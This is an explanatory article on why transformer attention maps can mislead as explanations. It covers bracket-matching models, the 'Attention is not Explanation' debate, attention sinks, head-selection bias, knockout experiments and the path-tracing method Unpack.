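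Even a head that spreads its weight evenly can satisfy it. For the prefix "[()", with a starting token in front, the head could combine these vectors:

| Token | Start | [ | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Vector | 0 | $p$ | $q$ | $-q$ |

The total is $0.25p$, and rescaling turns this into $p$. The MLP receives only $p$, which represents an open square bracket, so it can predict "]". The attention map is completely flat because the value vectors keep track of the open brackets, as a stack would. The models Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed at even weights were more than 99% accurate.

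They prove a similar result about single weight matrices. Deleting weights from a large random transformer in two different ways can produce networks that compute different functions but share a weight matrix.

### What the trained models learned

Training might still have tended to produce stack-like attention. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings shorter than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket and at most four open at once. Every model predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on strings of this kind. The second-layer attention maps were mostly not stack-like, and they changed with the random starting weights, the learning rate and how the model represented its input.

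The researchers measured this variation by training each design from 40 random starts and summing the squared differences between pairs of maps on one 16-bracket string. The average was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for maps filled with random weights. When they fixed the first layer's output to a simple code for bracket type and depth, the average fell to 0.24, so with this constraint the model learned much the same map each time.

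So the task doesn't determine the attention map. A map may still be informative about its own model, and Wen and colleagues accept that detailed analysis of one network can reveal how it works, but that analysis has to include more than the map. For example, their models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and the models that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse. Penalizing models during training for changing a prediction when extra matched brackets came first reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings.

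An attention map can also show a clear pattern that is irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to copy its input, which it did with over 96% accuracy. In one layer, the head attended to closing brackets, which looks meaningful but doesn't help with copying. The model can copy each token without attention because the residual stream already holds that token at its own position.

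*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) measures how much of a network's output bypasses attention in this way. In one example, most of the output bypassed the heads in layers 1 and 10, while a large share passed through the heads in layer 5. An attention map from layer 5 would therefore deserve more trust than an equally clear map from layer 1 or 10.

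### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers began arguing about such problems before most of them studied transformers. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly tested networks that read a text word by word in both directions and then use a single attention mechanism to average the resulting vectors. At the time, people often explained a prediction by highlighting the words with the most attention weight.

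Jain and Wallace expected a good explanation to agree with other measures of a word's importance. On film reviews, attention weights had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with a measure based on gradients, which estimate how much a small change to each word would change the output. The correlation was about 0.30 with the effect of deleting each word. (A value of 1 would mean identical rankings.)

Jain and Wallace also expected different attention weights to give a different prediction. One network rated a review as strongly negative while attending to "waste". They found another set of weights that concentrated on "was" and gave practically the same rating. On their text classification datasets, they could often change the weights almost completely while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. Exceptions included medical notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words determined the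 prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these alternative weights had been too easy to find, because Jain and Wallace chose them separately for each text and didn't require a trained attention mechanism to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether its networks needed attention. Making the attention weights uniform barely changed performance on two news datasets, and the paper dropped those datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." The same objection applies to a stack-like attention map in a model trained on balanced brackets, because uniform attention can also solve that task.

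They then trained a single network to imitate the original predictions across a whole dataset while using different attention. This worked, though the weights differed less than those that Jain and Wallace had found. To see whether the weights were still useful, they gave them to a simpler network that looked at each word without its context. The table shows the simpler network's F1 score, an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect:

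| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the imitating network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter, and in three of the four tasks the alternative weights were much less useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter still agreed that very different attention can produce similar predictions, and warned against treating a map as the only correct explanation of a decision.

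The two results are compatible, because learned attention can be informative even if different attention would give the same answer. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned these simpler classifiers, so the figures don't carry over to transformers, but one of Jain and Wallace's explanations does. They suspected that attention was misleading because the vector at each word already contained information from other words. In a transformer, this mixing happens again in every layer.

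People still cite both sides of this debate. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention to explain which laws apply to a case, and checks the explanations by removing the most attended sentences. This check is better than relying on the attention weights alone, but it tests how important the sentences are, not what the network took from them.

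### Weight and contribution

A head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight, so the weight alone doesn't show how much the token contributes. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09. A weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 5 contributes a vector of length 0.5, which is more than five times as long. An attention map would highlight the first token even though the second contributes more.

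This happens in real models such as BERT, an early language model without a causal mask, which gives large weights to the markers that separate passages of text. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* found that these markers contribute little because their vectors are short, and tend to be shorter where the weights are larger. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator markers, but only −0.06 for tokens other than special markers, commas and full stops. Weights are therefore most misleading for the tokens that stand out most on a map. In GPT-2, *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that tokens with low weights could have much longer value vectors than other tokens.

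Elhage and colleagues multiply each weight by the length of its vector. This helps with separator markers, but the bracket map in the example above would still be flat, because "[", "(" and ")" all contribute vectors of the same length. The map therefore could not show that the vectors for "(" and ")" cancel. To see that, one has to add the vectors or project them onto a direction that matters for the answer.

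### What averaging hides

Suppose a later block depends on a result from block A in half the inputs and from block B in the other half. A head that attends only to the required block and a head that always splits its attention equally between A and B have the same attention map when averaged over all inputs.

Entropy can distinguish them. For a head that gives block $b$ a share $p_b$ of its attention, the entropy in bits is

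$$H(p) = -\sum_b p_b \log_2 p_b .$$

It is 0 when all the attention goes to one block and 1 when two blocks get equal shares. The order of averaging makes the difference:

| Head | Averaged map (A, B) | Entropy of the averaged map | Average entropy of the separate maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches between A and B | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Always splits its attention | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

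The gap between the last two columns measures how much the head's attention varies from input to input. For two equally common patterns, it is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Jain and Wallace used to compare their original and alternative attention weights. This divergence can't exceed 1 bit, and the switching head reaches that limit. A head that puts only 90% of its attention on its main block has a gap of 0.53 bits.

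The distinction matters for reuse because a switching head might select the one needed result, while a splitting head might combine two. The averaged maps of the double-exponential model don't show which is happening. A large gap doesn't show that the head's attention follows the needed result, though, since it might follow the length of a block or a punctuation mark. A better test is to sort the inputs by where the needed result is and check whether the attention moves with it.

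*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes an attention head with two modes in the language model Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token in the text. If apostrophes preceded 2% of the positions in a sample, an averaged map would show about 98% of the weight on the first token, and a reader would probably dismiss the head as inactive.

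Averaging attention over heads can also hide differences. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. Averaged over heads, attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. Attention may have been the same in both cases, or a few heads may have differed and the difference was lost in the average. Averaging over the tokens of a long sentence similarly dilutes attention to a single number within it.

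### Attention sinks

The first token, which the Gemma head attends to by default, is an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention despite having little relevant content. Barbero and colleagues measured what share of the heads in three Llama 3.1 models gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. The share was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion.

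They argue that sinks stop the vectors at different positions from mixing too much. The value vector at the first token is often very short, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing. In Gemma 7B, changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", affected the vectors at other positions much more without the special token that normally starts the text.

A sink distorts block scores because the first token usually belongs to the first block. Take the layout of three 16-token blocks again, and a head that puts 80% of its weight on the first token and spreads the rest evenly. From the third block, its scores are:

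| Head | On block 1 | On block 2 | On block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its weight evenly | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Puts 80% on the first token | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Same head, leaving out the first token | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The second row is far above the uniform baseline, but nothing unusual remains after we leave out the first token and rescale the rest. The row is therefore not strong evidence that the model retrieves something from the first subtask.

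Because of the causal mask, a head that attends to the first token can retrieve little from it. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, no other token can update the first one through attention. If every prompt begins with the same special token, that token's vector is the same in every prompt and can't contain the result of a subtask. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis suggesting that sinks carry useful information. Even if they do, the information in a fixed first token's vector can't depend on the rest of the prompt, although the amount of attention the token receives can.

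Removing the special token from the prompts may not prevent sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained small language models without a fixed starting token, and a sink still formed at whatever token came first. But they found almost no sinks in models trained on texts of only 128 tokens, so sinks are a greater concern for large language models than for the small arithmetic models, whose inputs are often shorter than that.

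Attention sinks also differ in strength between heads in the same model. *Surgery* (2026) shows a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 of Llama 3 8B and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. An average over heads can therefore depend largely on how many of those heads have strong sinks.

### Choosing which heads to show

A paper can show only a few of a model's heads, and researchers naturally choose the clearest ones. This makes the model's attention look more structured than it is. Suppose the scores from the third block to the second vary between heads around the baseline of 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.10, for reasons unrelated to reuse. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest will average about 0.63 among 64 heads and about 0.72 among 1,024, the number of heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

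Averaging over more inputs, or choosing heads on one set of inputs and measuring them on another, doesn't help if the differences between heads are stable. One remedy is to decide which pair of blocks to measure, what baseline to use and how to select the heads before looking at any maps, then report the score for every head and run the same selection on a control model. If the best head in the control scores 0.70, a score of 0.72 in the model being studied is unremarkable.

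An untrained network is a weak control because its heads spread their attention almost evenly, so nearly any trained head looks structured by comparison. A model trained on the same problems in a different layout is a fairer control. Dense blocks on an attention map can also have causes unrelated to the task. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) links them to activation outliers, which are unusually large values in a model's internal vectors.

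Interventions need controls as much as attention maps do, and untrained networks are still useful for testing both methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. The standard analysis found activity that seemed related to social emotions. According to the paper, methods for studying neural networks, including probes and even causal analyses, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

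### How knockouts can mislead

Disabling a head tests more than looking at its map does, but the result depends on whether other parts of the network can take over its function. Wen and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that seem to disagree. In one, researchers disabled heads one at a time and left the others unchanged, and the most important heads tended not to have interpretable maps. In the other, the researchers removed heads gradually while training the rest to adapt, and most of the surviving heads had recognisable functions.

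Wen and colleagues suggest that the studies measured different kinds of importance. The first measured how much the existing network depends on a head, while the second tested which heads a network would keep if it could reorganise. When heads can compensate for one another, the first method may rate all of them as unimportant. Retraining avoids this, but the remaining heads may no longer do what they did in the original model.

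A knockout can also miss information that takes an indirect route. Researchers have studied one such route in GPT-2 Small, using prompts that mention two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Alice". Some heads detect at the second "Bob" that the name is a repeat. At the last token, other heads read this signal from the second "Bob" and make the model less likely to answer "Bob". Stopping the last token from attending to the first "Bob" would leave the signal intact, even though the first "Bob" is what makes the second one a repeat.

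Relay tokens like the second "Bob" can carry much more than the direct link. If a token gives an earlier position a weight of 0.05, but gives 0.5 to a relay that gave that position 0.5 in a lower layer, the indirect route has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Barbero and colleagues express the total as a sum over all such routes. The effect of a small change at position $i$ on the vector at position $j$ after $L$ layers is at most

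$$C^L \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} \bar{A}^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar{A}^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\,\bar{A}^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

where each $\bar{A}$ combines the weights of all heads in a layer and includes the residual connection, and $C$ is a constant. The formula treats the attention weights as fixed and gives only an upper limit. It also shows how many routes a single knockout leaves open. Between two positions 20 tokens apart in a 32-layer model, there are about 78 trillion.

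A knockout may also do damage unrelated to missing information. Barbero and colleagues trained a small language model with the same special token at the start of every text, then removed that token during testing. The loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so the model typically gave the correct next token about 1/130 as much probability. The special token contained no information about the text, so the damage came from the model never having learned to work without a sink. A model trained without a fixed starting token was practically unaffected when they made the same change.

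Blocking attention to the entire first subtask could cause similar damage if the block includes the attention sink, which is a good reason to leave the first token visible.

### Tracing paths with Unpack

Path-level methods try to follow information through several layers at once. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) introduced one called Unpack, which needs only one ordinary run of the model. It divides the score of a chosen output token among the heads and MLPs that contributed to it, then traces each share back through earlier layers to the input tokens.

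At a head, Unpack first divides the credit among the positions the head read. If credit $I$ arrives at a head at position $i$, position $j$ receives

$$I_j = I \cdot \frac{A_{ij}\,(u_j \cdot d)}{\sum_k A_{ik}\,(u_k \cdot d)}$$

where $d$ is the direction that matters. For the final output, this is the direction that raises the chosen token's score. Further back, it is the direction of what the attention layer actually wrote. (The method limits the result when positive and negative terms nearly cancel.) If the two vectors of length 0.1 and 5 from the earlier example both point along $d$, the token with 90% of the weight gets only 15% of the credit.

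The same formula recovers the stack from the flat bracket map. After "[()", the head's output points along $p$. In the construction from Wen and colleagues' proof, $q$ is perpendicular to $p$, so the formula gives all the credit to the unmatched "[" and none to the matched pair.

Unpack then divides each position's credit equally between the head's queries, keys and values, and passes it to the components that produced them. This separates information that affected where the head read from information that the head moved. In a test for reuse, a path through the values would suggest that the head moved information from the earlier block, while a path through the keys would suggest that information stored there helped determine where the head read.

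Chen and colleagues tested Unpack on 100 sentences like the one about Alice and Bob, where earlier researchers had established the main connections by path patching. For each connection, they ranked all the heads that could have supplied the input, leaving out those in the first layer:

| Connection | Median rank | Share of cases where Unpack found it |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that suppress the repeated name → queries of heads that copy a name | 1 | 100% |
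| Heads that detect a duplicate → values of the suppressing heads | 1 | 95% |
| Induction heads → values of the suppressing heads | 2 | 96% |
| Heads that read the previous token → keys of the induction heads | 3 | 98% |

The results also supported the distinction between queries and keys. The suppressing heads ranked first as inputs to the name-copying heads' queries but only tenth as inputs to their keys. An attention map shows the combined effect of queries and keys, so it couldn't have shown this difference.

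Chen and colleagues also computed a simpler Unpack score, which measures how strongly one component affects others. They compared it with the damage done by removing that component's output from what later layers read. In models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rank correlation between the two within a layer was between 0.72 and 0.96.

But credit doesn't always mean that a component matters for the task. Parts of the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, including control sentences with three different names, where there was no repetition to detect. By contrast, the components that path patching had identified in the third to seventh layers appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control sentences. For those in the eighth and ninth layers, the drop was only about 15 points, no larger than for some components outside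 the known circuit.

Matched control prompts are therefore important even for a path-level method, but some tasks don't have any. Dividing credit equally between queries, keys and values is also a choice, so a ranking within one of them is easier to interpret than a comparison between them. The method discards very small shares, so paths with little credit may disappear.

Chen and colleagues recommend using Unpack to find routes that researchers can then test by intervention. In the running example, a path back to the block that holds the 7 would still need such a test, because the path might carry the 4 instead of the 7.
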